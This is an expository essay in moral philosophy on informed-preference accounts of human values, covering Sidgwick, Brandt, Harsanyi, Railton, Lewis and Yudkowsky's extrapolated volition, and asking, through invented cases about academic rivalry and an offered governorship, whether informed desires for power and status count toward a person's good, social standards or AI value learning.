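# Informed-preference accounts of human values, and whether desires for power and status belong in them

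## What does it mean to define a person's values by informed preferences?

An informed-preference account of human values holds that a person's values are what they would prefer if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned without error. The account starts from the person's present wants and corrects them, because people want many things out of ignorance or confusion. Philosophers call this imagined correction idealisation. They developed the idea mostly within the theory of well-being, which asks what makes a life go well for the person living it. There the account competes with hedonism, which identifies a good life with pleasant experience, and with objective-list theories, which hold that things such as knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they want them.

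Desires for power and social status are a hard case for informed-preference accounts. People who have these desires are not clearly making a mistake, but satisfying them often leaves someone else worse off.

### The simple view and the glass of petrol

The informed-preference account grew out of a simpler view, that what is good for people is getting what they want. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) sets out a version in which the thing wanted only has to happen; the person need not feel satisfied by it. Most defenders add that stronger desires count for more. Much of the view's appeal comes from an idea Heathwood takes from the philosopher Peter Railton, that it is hard to believe we could benefit someone by giving her things she doesn't care about and never will.

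False beliefs complicate the link between what people desire and what they have reason to do. In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin. Williams thinks it more natural to say that the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, and only believes he has one, although he would be acting rationally relative to his false belief if he drank it. Williams therefore amends the crude rule that every desire supplies a reason. Under the amended rule, a desire gives a person no reason for an act if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that the act would serve it.

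Williams was writing about reasons for action, and the case is less clear when applied to well-being. The man can be said to have two desires, one for gin and one for whatever is in this bottle. Petrol doesn't satisfy the desire for gin, so the simple view correctly implies no benefit there. But petrol does satisfy the desire for the contents of the bottle, so the simple view also implies that a mouthful of it is good for him. A defender of the view might reply that he wants the contents only because he wants gin, and that such dependent desires should not count.

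That reply does not work for an example from Heathwood. A man craves a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, and it really is cherry pie. The standard remedy is to count what he would want if he knew and vividly appreciated the facts, since he would then probably no longer want the pie.

Heathwood has also defended the simple view against this case, arguing that eating the pie is good in itself for the man but bad for him on balance, because the illness will frustrate many of his later desires. This is a serious answer, and it means that the petrol and pie cases do not refute the simple view outright. But whoever adds up the frustrated desires still has to know about the allergy. The two approaches differ more sharply when knowledge would change the desire itself. Suppose a man longs for high office but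 would stop longing for it if he could picture what his days in office would be like. His desire counts on the simple view for as long as he has it, but not on an informed-preference account.

### What the correction changes

An actual preference is one that a person has now, given their current beliefs. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, illustrate how actual and informed preferences differ with the example of Ahmed, who wants to catch the seven o'clock train and wrongly thinks he must leave home at six. He prefers leaving at six to leaving at half past. His informed preference is to leave at half past six, because he likes being at home and would still catch the train. Idealising preferences also removes faults of reasoning. Someone who prefers ice cream to pie, pie to cake and cake to ice cream has circular preferences, which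 no ranking of what is better for them could match.

Theorists disagree about how much further the correction may go. Some require the idealised person to keep their actual fundamental values, as Greaves and Lederman note, while others let those values change too. Greaves and Lederman insist that "rational" must not assume a prior judgment about which lives are worth living, such as the judgment that a life spent counting blades of grass is worthless. So a theorist who says that no rational person would want to dominate others, because domination is worthless, is relying on some other theory of value, and the appeal to preferences adds nothing.

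How a correction works depends on whether the desire is instrumental or intrinsic. An instrumental desire is for something as a means to something else, while an intrinsic desire is for something for its own sake. Heathwood gives the example of a woman who wants snow in the mountains purely for the sake of her skiing trip. If she has to cancel the trip, the snow does her no good. Facts about means can undo an instrumental desire directly. If an ambitious official learns that promotion will not bring the security she wants it for, she loses her reason for wanting it. Such facts do not remove the reason for an intrinsic desire for promotion. That desire may still give way, because, as Williams points out, a person can lose a desire by getting a more concrete sense of what its fulfilment would involve, but nothing guarantees this.

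Whether a person endorses a desire, meaning that on reflection they want to have it, is a separate test from whether the desire is informed. Heathwood discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone injects you with an addictive drug and then supplies it for life. You wake each morning with a fierce desire for the next dose, and you get it. You might know every fact about the drug and still wish you were free of the craving. One proposal is to count only the desires that people want to have. Heathwood objects that this excludes too much, since unreflective people and animals have no attitudes toward their own desires, yet their lives are not all worthless. Whether or not the proposal works as a general rule, the distinction applies to status, because a fully informed person can want admiration and be ashamed of wanting it.

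### Three jobs for one account

"What a person values" can mean several things, depending on what the answer is for.

An informed-preference account can be used to define what is good for a person, but it then has to exclude some preferences. Greaves and Lederman restrict the theory to self-regarding preferences because, they observe, the preferences that lead people to give to charity do not seem to be about the giver's own well-being. The giver still cares about the cause, perhaps more than about anything in her own life, so a person's values include more than what benefits her.

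The account may instead supply the inputs to a moral or social standard, a rule for weighing the interests of many people. This requires comparing their interests, and preferences alone do not obviously provide a way to do so. Greaves and Lederman illustrate this with two people, Emily and Faruk, who each have a complete ranking of possible states of affairs. Nothing in the two rankings shows whether Emily's gain from a policy is larger than Faruk's loss. A separate question is whether wanting something badly gives a person a stronger claim to it. In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) argued that standards based only on the preferences of the people affected lead to judgments about urgency that conflict strongly with our intuitions, and that in practice we seem to use objective standards instead. He conceded that the reasons for doing so seemed inconclusive and possibly circular. John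 Rawls, quoted near the start of the collection *Preferences*, said that wants, however intense, "are not by themselves reasons in matters of justice".

A desire can count toward what is good for a person without counting toward a social standard. According to Heathwood, some desire theorists accept that people who enjoy cruelty are no worse off for it, but add that we can still condemn the desire morally. On that view, fulfilling the desire is good for the cruel person, but it remains open whether a social standard should give it any weight.

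The most recent use of informed-preference accounts is to say what an AI system should aim at. Value learning is the attempt to infer what people value from preference data (records of their choices or ratings) so that a system can act on it. The petrol case shows why designers might prefer informed preferences as the target, since a household robot that followed the man's request to the letter would serve him petrol and tonic. But a system that works for one user also affects other people, so its designers need a view about whose desires count against other people's, as well as about what is good for the user. For example, a manager might still want power over her staff when fully informed. Getting it might be good for her, but it does not follow that a fair standard would weigh her wish against theirs, or that an AI system should help her get it.

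### Power over people and control of one's own life

Power here means control over outcomes that matter to other people. Psychologists use similar definitions. For example, *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines power as the ability to influence others through control over resources or the capacity to punish.

In ordinary speech, "power" can also mean the ability to run one's own life. *A two-factor scale of perceived power* (Kim and May, 2025) presents a questionnaire that measures the two kinds of power separately. "People take orders from me" measures what the paper calls social power, and "I have full control over what I do" measures personal power. Among 275 students at an American university, a two-factor model fitted the answers much better than a one-factor model, and the correlation between the factors was about zero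 (0.01). The correlation varied across the paper's other samples, so the two may not always be independent. The scale also measures how much power people feel they have, not how much they want.

Even so, the distinction affects how to interpret a person who says she wants power. She may want others to take her orders, or she may want to stop taking theirs. Only the first wish, by itself, requires somebody to obey her. In practice the two overlap, since a woman who wants control over her own working day may need authority over the colleagues it depends on. Having personal power also doesn't make a person fully self-governing. Kim and May imagine a son who resists his parents' pressure to become a doctor and then chooses law, which does not suit his real interests. He has resisted their influence without making a choice that is authentically his own.

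### Status, fear and rank

Status is the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person. Anderson and colleagues add that people give it to those who seem able and willing to help them reach their goals. Because seeming able is enough, a confident but incompetent person can gain a lot of status. Status also depends on the group, so someone may have high status at work but low status in her family.

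Power and status often go together, but they are different. *Examining the Connection Between Position-Based Power and Social Status across Seventy Cultures* (Wasiel, Górski and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an unpopular manager who can still fire people with an esteemed professor who has little direct power over her students. In its survey of 18,096 people, participants who saw powerholders as having more influence and control also tended to see them as more respected and useful. This held in most cultural regions, but not in the Western or post-Soviet ones. These are correlations between perceptions, so they don't show whether power earns respect or respect brings power.

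Researchers disagree about whether deference given out of fear counts as status. Henrich and Gil-White call influence gained through threat or fear "dominance" and influence that others freely grant to the skilled or knowledgeable "prestige", a distinction that *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* adopts. Tracy and Witkower (2026), in *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, treat both as routes to high rank, while acknowledging that the theory has critics. *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* (2020) describes conflict models of status among the rival theories. In these models, stable hierarchies rest on coerced deference, whether or not anyone thinks the person at the top is valuable. Anderson and colleagues, by contrast, exclude dominance from status altogether.

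Their usage is more helpful here. Under it, a man who wants others to fear him wants a form of power, and we can learn nothing about him from evidence that people want "status". A study that doesn't distinguish power from status can't show which one its subjects wanted.

Even when status is freely given, wanting it can mean wanting to be respected or wanting to be ranked above others. Everyone in an orchestra can have the respect of all the rest, but only one player can be the most admired. The wish to be the most admired is a positional desire, a desire to stand higher than others, which not everyone can satisfy at once. Anderson and colleagues' definition of status has elements of both. It includes respect, which can be mutual, but they also describe conferring status as putting another person in a higher position than oneself, and they remark that a rich person gains no standing from wealth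 alone in the eyes of someone equally rich. Because status is local, two friends can each defer to the other, one on music and one on money, which eases the scarcity a little. This does not help someone who wants to come first in the same field as everybody else.

### Three questions about these desires

Someone who knew what holding office or being admired is actually like, including the drawbacks, might or might not still want power or status. If they would stop wanting it, an informed-preference account excludes that desire from the person's values without further argument.

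A person may want to rule over others without making any mistake of fact or logic, so more information cannot settle whether that desire should count among their values. The answer may depend on whether the account is meant to define that person's own good, a standard for a whole society, or the aims of an AI system.

Researchers can't observe informed preferences, so they have to infer them from what people say and choose, which may not be reliable evidence of what people want. For example, a candidate who wants power has every reason to describe this as a wish to serve, and may well believe it. This is an example of self-justification, in which people adjust their reports, beliefs or even desires so that their conduct and motives look right. Where self-justification is common, survey answers will understate how much people want power, and the records from which AI systems learn may understate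 it too.

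## How do the main theories correct a person's desires?

Murphy (1999) says desire theorists of well-being agree that what counts is what a person would want in a "hypothetical desire situation", an imagined setting as favourable as possible for forming desires. They disagree about what that setting must contain. In some theories, the person only learns facts she was missing. In others, she is exposed to the facts repeatedly, a better-informed version of her gives advice, or the test is whether she wants to have the desires she has.

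An invented case shows how the theories differ. Ana is a chemist who wants to head her university department. She wants the job partly for the work, because she believes the head decides whom to hire. She also wants to outrank Marek, a colleague who joined in the same year and has already been promoted ahead of her once. Her desire to outrank him is partly instrumental, because she expects that beating him will end the sting she feels whenever someone praises him. It is also partly intrinsic, because she would want to stand above him even if nothing else came of it. She grew up with an older sister, and their parents praised whichever girl had done better. When friends ask why she is applying, she mentions only the work.

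Ana is wrong about two things. At her university the dean makes the appointments, while the head deals mostly with budgets and complaints. Winning would also take away the sting for only about a month.

### Foresight and repetition

The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick set out an early version of the correction in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. On his definition, a person's good on the whole is what she would now desire and seek, given her present impulses, if she accurately foresaw the consequences of every course of action open to her and adequately imagined what they would be like. This foresight has to be emotional as well as intellectual. Someone who has read that heads of department handle complaints, for example, may never have pictured a whole afternoon of it. Sidgwick was not fully content with this definition, because he thought the ordinary idea of a person's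 good also includes a dictate of reason to pursue it.

With such a forecast, Ana sees that she would not be choosing her colleagues, and she loses much of her interest in the work. She also sees that Marek will win a large grant in the spring and that she will mind as much as ever, which removes the instrumental part of the rivalry. Foresight affects the intrinsic part less. If she wants to stand above Marek whatever follows, she foresees that the headship would put her there. Picturing the scene might make her wish seem petty or might strengthen it, and Sidgwick's definition allows either outcome.

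Sidgwick's forecast covers only what a desire would lead to. The American philosopher Richard Brandt also considered how people come to have their desires. Velleman (1988) calls the definition of "good" in Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) closely akin to Sidgwick's, but Brandt based his procedure for correcting desires on the psychology of learning. He named it "cognitive psychotherapy". Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, quotes Brandt's description of it as "confronting desires with relevant information, by repeatedly representing it", in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. The treatment is hypothetical, and Sennett warns against confusing it with any real school of therapy.

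Brandt applies the treatment to intrinsic desires and aversions, which he identifies as those that would persist if the person put all thought of consequences out of mind. The person then repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind. Brandt rules out all other influences during the treatment, including evaluative language, rewards and punishments, artificially induced relaxation, and anyone whose prestige impresses her, because each could introduce someone's values into a process that is supposed to contain only facts and logic. A desire is irrational if it would not survive "in the presence of vivid awareness of knowable propositions". Brandt counts every other desire as rational, and Sennett objects that he gives no argument for excluding a third group of desires that are neither rational nor irrational.

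Repetition matters to Brandt because he thinks people acquire desires through conditioning and can unlearn them in similar ways. Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* describes three ways to unlearn a desire. A person can pair the attractive thing with something unpleasant, or stop pairing it with the pleasant thing that first made it attractive. She can also remind herself how the thing in front of her differs from the things she originally learned to like or fear. This third method, called discrimination, matters most to Brandt's argument.

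Brandt names four sources of mistaken desire, which Piper illustrates:

- False belief. Someone wants to be a stockbroker because he thinks his parents' great wish for him is financial security, when they care more about whether he is happy.
- Artificial arousal in upbringing and culture. People pick up a desire or aversion from those around them, or from advertising, without any experience of the thing itself. Piper's example is a dislike of some low-prestige occupation that may be quite satisfying in practice.
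- Generalising from untypical cases. One dog bit him, so he expects all dogs to bite.
- Exaggeration after early deprivation. Childhood powerlessness may produce a drive to accumulate power, and childhood neglect a drive for recognition.

These examples come close to the subject of power and status, but Piper gives them in her own words, and they may be hers rather than Brandt's. The example of the low-prestige job also concerns a mistaken aversion to low standing, not a mistaken desire for high standing. In Brandt's own description of the therapy, "prestige" refers to the influence that a respected person might have over someone undergoing it. His definitions don't make a desire for power or status irrational in itself.

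A sad history also does not make a desire irrational by itself. Almost any learned attachment, even affection for one's mother, could conceivably weaken under enough reflection of this kind. So Brandt adds the restriction, which Piper quotes, that a desire is irrational "only to the extent that repeated self-stimulations would actually diminish it". He accepts that some desires learned firmly in early childhood will withstand any amount of this reflection, and that these count as rational.

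Suppose that whenever Ana imagines Marek's face at the announcement, she also recalls that her parents praised whichever sister did better, that Marek is not her sister, and that nobody now gives affection on those terms. By Brandt's definition, her wish to beat him is irrational if it fades over the months and rational if it stays, however childish its origin. Brandt's therapy can therefore change her desire to beat Marek for its own sake, which foresight may not. But the result depends on how Ana happens to respond. A more stubborn colleague with the same history could do the same exercise and keep the same wish, which would then count as rational. Sennett objects that in Brandt's theory it makes no difference whether a person responds to the facts as she should.

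### Considered judgment

The economist John Harsanyi made a related complaint in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. An addict might conclude, after careful thought, that he would be much better off without his drug, and still have a craving that no amount of vivid reflection removes. Brandt would have to call the craving rational. Harsanyi finds this unacceptable because whether the craving is rational would then depend on a psychological process outside the addict's rational control, even though the addict can judge the question for himself.

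Harsanyi starts with a person's actual preferences, which her choices and statements indicate. He then considers what she would prefer if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it. He uses these informed preferences to define her utility, the measure of how well off she is.

Harsanyi requires preferences to be genuine as well as informed. He discards compulsions, like a neurotic's constant hand-washing, and preferences that come from self-deception. People pretend to have tastes they consider fashionable or sophisticated, and some come to believe they really have them.

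The procedure ranks alternatives, and Harsanyi insists that this ranking cannot be inferred from how strong a person's desires feel. Jack, a heavy smoker, decides to quit and then lights up anyway. His desire to smoke may be more intense than his desire to quit. But he says that he would much prefer to quit, and he has gone to a doctor for help, so Harsanyi takes quitting to be his real preference. Ana's rivalry could be like Jack's craving. It might be the strongest thing she feels about the headship and still count for little when she compares the whole job, including the complaints and budgets, with another five years in the laboratory under somebody else.

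Outranking Marek might instead count for a lot. Harsanyi holds that once two people have the same correct information, any remaining difference between their preferences must come from their attitudes, which temperament, experience and social influence have shaped. Information can correct Ana's belief about who does the hiring without settling how much weight she should give to outranking Marek.

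Harsanyi describes one way such a weight can become inflated. People often come to value for its own sake something they first wanted as a means, a process he calls transmutation. For example, an engineering student learns mathematics because he needs it for calculations and then finds that he loves it. Transmutation can enrich a life, but Harsanyi warns that it can also lead people to centre their lives on making money, seeking status or keeping fit, at the expense of activities with much greater intrinsic value. He thinks they do this against their own informed preferences. If Ana first wanted rank because senior staff got better laboratories, and now wants rank itself, her desire has been transmuted. That alone doesn't discredit it, since the engineer's love of mathematics came about in the same way. To discredit it, she would have to judge that the rivalry was crowding out things she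 cares about more.

Harsanyi does not reject the desire for status in general. Early in the same paper he lists social status, along with money, success and other people's love and respect, among the things people want in reality and not merely as a pleasant illusion. But his later list of the basic desires human beings share mentions neither status nor power over others, though it includes the freedom to control one's own life and worthwhile accomplishments of some kind. He gives that list only as examples, so the omission is at most weak evidence that he doesn't consider status and power basic desires.

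Ana tells her friends that she is interested in the work. If she has talked herself into an enthusiasm for administration that she doesn't have, Harsanyi's rule against self-deception removes this respectable part of her desire and leaves the rivalry. He does exclude preferences about other people's lives when he combines many people's utilities into a social total, but that is a separate step from correcting Ana's own preferences.

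### Advice from a better-informed self

Asking what Ana would prefer if she knew everything relevant raises a problem, because learning it all might change her tastes and needs. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose fully informed counterpart has studied mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems. The counterpart's wish to tackle a hard problem is a poor guide to what would make the labourer's life go well.

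Harsanyi deals with a similar example about caviar by describing the options more specifically. A man who has never trained his palate has an informed preference for eating caviar with a trained palate, but not with the palate he has. Peter Railton instead asks what the informed self would want for the actual self.

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton starts with an actual person, A, and imagines him with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and no faults in his reasoning about means and ends. This improved version, A-Plus, also has complete knowledge of A's body, psychology, circumstances and history, and of the laws of nature that bear on them. Philosophers call such a figure an ideal advisor. Railton then asks what A-Plus would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if he were in A's actual condition. In another paper from the same year, which Shemmer quotes, Railton defines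 a person's good as "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he contemplated his present situation from such a standpoint.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, can see that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse, and that clear fluids would help him recover. He can also see how little Lonnie will enjoy drinking them. Knowing all this, Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. According to Railton, facts about Lonnie's body and situation make the fluids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus's wish only reflects those facts.

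Railton asks what A-Plus would want A to want, rather than what A-Plus wants for himself, because the two can have very different interests. He points out that A-Plus presumably wants no more information for himself, since there is none left to acquire, but learning can clearly still benefit A. If A-Plus imagined being back in A's position, knowing as little as A does, he might well want to want more knowledge. Railton admits that A-Plus may be unable to set his own desires aside completely when he imagines this. He compares the problem to a measuring instrument that disturbs the thing it measures, and says ordinary methods of sampling people's preferences have the same defect.

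Under Railton's procedure, Ana's advisor, Ana-Plus, has to treat Ana's rivalry as one of the facts about her. Ana-Plus may have no interest in beating anybody, but she has to consider what she would want if she had Ana's temperament and Ana's memories of her sister. She might see that Ana would be wretched working under Marek, and that the headship, though much of it is dull, would suit her better than any other job on offer. Or she might see that the contest is spoiling Ana's evenings, and that Ana could stop caring about it if she joined another research group. Ana-Plus could also want Ana to get the headship but to pursue it for the sake of the work, because she would get more out of the job that way. The advisor can therefore assess Ana's desire separately from what she desires, which foresight alone does not do.

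The advice need not be morally improving. Railton allows that people might have objective interests in things that others find wrong or repulsive, and that some people may be "put together in a way" that makes unattractive things essential to their flourishing. He prefers to criticise such ends on moral grounds, as some desire theorists do with cruelty. Shemmer objects that Railton never says what standard the advisor should use. Zhuang (2025) argues in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that the account has trouble explaining intrinsic interests, such as a love of music.

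### Wanting to want

The American philosopher David Lewis also gave a central role to the desire to have a desire, but he attributed it to the person doing the valuing, with no separate advisor. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he proposed that valuing something means desiring to desire it. On his account, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which means having the fullest imaginative acquaintance with it.

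On Lewis's account, we test whether something is valuable, such as a free and unattached life, by imagining as fully as we can what it would be like to have it, and then seeing whether we desire to desire it. If a person has little idea what it is like to live without loyalty or love, wanting such a life does not show that it is valuable. Lewis doesn't require the encyclopaedic knowledge that Railton gives to A-Plus. His account also allows for desires that a person has but does not value, such as an unwelcome craving for a drug.

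Lewis's test applies to Ana's desire to outrank Marek for its own sake. Suppose she imagines in full detail a year of being above him, finds that it would thrill her, and wishes that it wouldn't. Then she desires to outrank him but does not value outranking him. Her desire fails Lewis's test even if it never fades, whereas a desire that never faded would have passed Brandt's. If she is glad to be competitive, the desire may pass. But if she is glad only because rivalry keeps her working late, she seems to value the work and treat the rivalry as a means to it. Lewis also defined a value in terms of what *we* would value, so a wish that only Ana would endorse may not make outranking a colleague a value.

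### Wishes that have to cohere

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, asked the more practical question of what goal designers should give a superintelligent machine. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he answers that it should act on what humanity would want under certain idealised conditions, to the extent that people's wishes would then agree. Arbital's encyclopaedia entry *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* covers the same idea applied to one person, and lists the theories of Harsanyi and Railton among the idea's closest antecedents.

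In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his "volition". To work out a person's volition, the machine would extrapolate from a detailed model of that person's mind to what the person would want under four conditions.

One condition is that we knew more, which would correct Fred's mistake about the diamond and Ana's about the dean. Another is that we "thought faster", by which Yudkowsky also means thinking better. Given another week to think, someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would prefer a much simpler method. Ana might likewise realise that she could influence hiring by joining the committee that advises the dean, without becoming head.

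The condition that matters most for the rivalry is that we were more the people we wished we were. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The machine looks inside Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It then checks whether Fred would disown the real motive. He would, because he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The same check applies to Ana's milder case. Her desire to beat Marek drops out if she wishes she were less competitive. Otherwise, exposing her motive changes nothing.

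The remaining condition is that we "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky doesn't want to extrapolate people as if each lived alone, because people change through contact with one another. A few more years of working alongside Marek might make the rivalry worse or turn it into friendship.

Yudkowsky adds that the extrapolation should be done as we would wish. The machine would have to determine whether Fred wants a given desire to count before determining what his volition favours, which brings the proposal close to Lewis's test. Similarly, the Arbital entry counts arguments that a person would on reflection recognise as valid, and excludes things that merely change her mind, such as an image that hacks the brain. Brandt excluded prestige and relaxation from his therapy for a comparable reason.

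Yudkowsky also uses three terms to describe how far an extrapolation can be trusted. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is, "muddle" is how much the person's wishes contradict one another, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Ana would accept the news about the dean as soon as she heard it, so the distance there is short. It might take years of argument to convince her that she was better off without the rivalry, so that distance would be longer. Yudkowsky thinks a human friend should not go beyond what the other person would readily accept, because people are bad at such extrapolations and too fond of interfering in one another's lives for their own good.

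The coherence rule then combines the volitions the machine has extrapolated for each person. The machine acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and there is no strong opposition. Unlike majority voting, the rule considers how strong and clear the wishes are, so a firm, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might offset a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also requires more agreement for steering the future towards one particular outcome than for ruling an outcome out. If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

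The coherence rule can block a desire that has passed every other test. Suppose that Ana, fully informed and at peace with her competitiveness, still wants to stand above Marek, and that Marek, equally well informed, wants to stand above her. Neither has made a mistake, but at most one of them can get what they want. The rest of humanity presumably has no strong view about which of them should win, so the machine would have no grounds for helping either. It wouldn't necessarily stop them from competing, because that would also require enough people to agree that such contests should not happen. Ana, Marek and many others might even agree that they want to live in a world where colleagues compete for rank, although each hopes to come first.

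## Can full information settle what a person would want?

The procedures for correcting desires depend on there being a fact about what a person would want if she were fully informed. Between 1988 and 1995 several philosophers argued that there may be no such fact, or that if there is one, it may have no authority over the actual person. A later objection is that anyone who thinks things are good because people want them needs a reason for correcting those desires at all.

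Power over other people is a hard case for full-information accounts, because many people have never had it and having it may change them. Suppose Daniel, a ship's doctor, is offered the governorship of a remote island by his government. He would appoint the officials, run the courts and be able to expel anyone he liked. Daniel wonders whether he would want the post if he knew what it was like. To be fully informed, he would have to know how it feels to govern after ten years, when people have stopped contradicting him. He would also have to know how his life at sea would feel to a man who had never governed. It isn't obvious that one person can know both, or that he would reach the same verdict whichever he learned first.

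### The same facts in different pictures

In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Velleman (1988) retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor weighing a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt would have him ask whether he would prefer the new job after repeated, vivid reflection on the facts. Velleman doubts that this question has a single answer. To reflect on facts, a person has to represent them in particular words, images or stories, and two equally accurate representations can affect his desires differently. So unless the test specifies which representation to use, it doesn't determine what the professor would want.

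Suppose the governor of Daniel's island hears forty petitions a week. Daniel might be indifferent if he learns this as a number, but thrilled or disgusted if he pictures forty people waiting in a corridor with their hats in their hands.

A defender of Brandt can reply that the person should go through every accurate representation, and that only the desires that persist throughout should count. This works in easy cases. The man in Williams's example won't want petrol in his glass under any accurate description of it. It works less well for Daniel, whose wish to govern and wish to stay at sea may both come and go with the description. If they do, the stricter test excludes both and doesn't help him decide about the offer. The order of the descriptions may also matter. The people in the corridor may look different to him just after he has read the islanders' letters than just after he has tried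 on the uniform.

### Living every life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that a forecast like Sidgwick's is unworkable when the things to be compared are whole lives. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An informed person's preference between two lives has authority only if she knows accurately what each would be like for her.
2. Reports cannot give her all of this knowledge, because some of it comes only from having the experience.
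3. If she lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones change how she experiences the later ones.
4. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she experiences each one fresh, but she may judge the lives differently from inside each of them, and no neutral standpoint exists from which to settle the disagreement.
5. Therefore no single informed standpoint can rank all the lives open to her.

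Daniel could try each method. He could learn from the memoirs of former governors that a man gets used to being obeyed, but reading this would not give him the feeling of being used to it. He could govern for ten years and then go back to the ship, but he would then experience the sickbay as a former governor. It might be a relief or a humiliation, and neither is how it would feel to a doctor who had never left. If he spent his life at sea first and governed afterward, he would have the same problem with governing, because he would reach the island with habits fixed by a lifetime at sea.

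If Daniel forgot one life before living the other, he would experience each afresh, but he might judge whichever life he was living, governing or staying at sea, to be the better one. If he then recovered both sets of memories at once, he would be a new character with his own preferences, and someone would have to explain why those preferences should decide the matter. Sobel also suggests that a being who remembered so many lives might think the actual person's life so poor that the being would wish him dead.

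Shemmer thinks the argument succeeds against Railton's view as Railton stated it. To find the best way of experiencing an event, the advisor would have to occupy, at the same time, points of view that exclude one another.

The requirement of perfect knowledge is the part of the argument most open to challenge. People regularly compare lives on partial evidence, and they often get it right. Nobody needs to spend ten years in a dungeon to rank that below ten years at sea. A defender might also argue that someone with enough facts about a life can judge it without experiencing it from the inside. If some well-informed versions of Daniel would choose the island while others would choose the ship, the defender can say that neither life is better for him.

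This is a good reply, but it gives up the complete ranking that a full-information account seemed to provide. It also doesn't help in cases like Daniel's, where one of the lives would change the standards he uses to compare them. He can know that ten years of deference would make him enjoy deference, but he still has to decide whether that enjoyment is a reason to go.

### Advice from a stranger

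*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) begins with choices between a secular and a religious life, and between a life in the arts and one in business. Making such a choice changes what a person loves and hates, and it is unclear how she can compare the two sets of loves and hates in advance.

Rosati argues that a fully informed advisor might lack authority over what is good for a person. She holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. But an advisor who fully understood all the person's options might need emotional capacities that the person lacks, and so might care about different things. The advisor's wishes might then not move the person, and it would be hard to see why they should determine the person's good. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults.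 Her advisor must empathize with the friends to understand the discomfort she causes. If the woman lacks that empathy, the advisor's wishes may mean as little to her as a chocolate lover's order means to someone who hates chocolate.

The objection applies to Daniel in two ways. An advisor who felt the islanders' fear of the governor might recoil from the post, but if Daniel has little sympathy for others, he could ask why that reaction should guide him. Or an advisor who had governed for ten years and loved it might urge Daniel to take the job even if he dislikes giving orders.

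Rosati isn't sure how far the argument goes. As Shemmer reports, she allows that an informed self can have authority without being the same person in the ordinary sense, provided that it addresses the concerns that made someone want a wider view. But she also warns that becoming fully informed would change a personality so much that the person might acquire repugnant traits. This is a serious worry about power, because the trait that leads an experienced ruler to recommend ruling could be one that his younger self would have been ashamed of.

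Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals about what sort of person to be help motivate her, so a full-information account can include them. If Daniel wants to remain someone who can bear contradiction, his advisor must consider that. This answers part of the worry, but it doesn't explain how an advisor who has stopped caring about the ideal should weigh it.

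Sarch (2010) rejects Rosati's starting point, that something can benefit a person only if she is capable of caring about it. He argues that none of Rosati's five arguments for this view succeeds. If he is right, the advisor's strangeness matters less. But a desire theorist who accepts this defence gives up much of the original reason for tying a person's good to her desires.

Rosati also argues that the idea of a fully informed advisor is incoherent. Choosing between peach and licorice ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. To appreciate either life fully, a normal person must already be a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would be so changeable that they would have no settled character on which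 to base a preference.

Norlin answers that this shows only that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to hard puzzles, not that one is impossible. He adds that both of Rosati's arguments target only accounts that require a person to know everything about her options. An account that required her to know everything she is capable of knowing might be acceptable to Rosati, who writes of ordinary conditions in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Daniel could meet that standard and probably still not know what ten years of power would do to him.

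### How much information is full?

Theorists disagree about how much information to require. Murphy notes that Sidgwick and Railton appeal to perfect or full information, while Brandt requires only knowledge of established facts. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, finds problems with both standards.

Full information doesn't determine what is good for a person. Learning everything relevant would take her many lifetimes, and her judgment could change with each addition. If the theorist stops the process early, the result depends on where he stops. For example, if he limits the facts to the science of her day, her good depends on when she lived. Smoking would be bad for someone born in 1990 but not for someone born in 1850 with identical lungs. If he instead removes the human limits on memory and attention, he has to imagine a mind to which the ordinary laws of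 psychology don't apply, and we have no basis for saying what that mind would want.

One answer is that these theories describe an ideal, so the limits of human brains don't matter. The laws of psychology describe present brains, and physics allows larger ones. There may be a fact about what Daniel would want if somebody enlarged his memory and gave him enough time.

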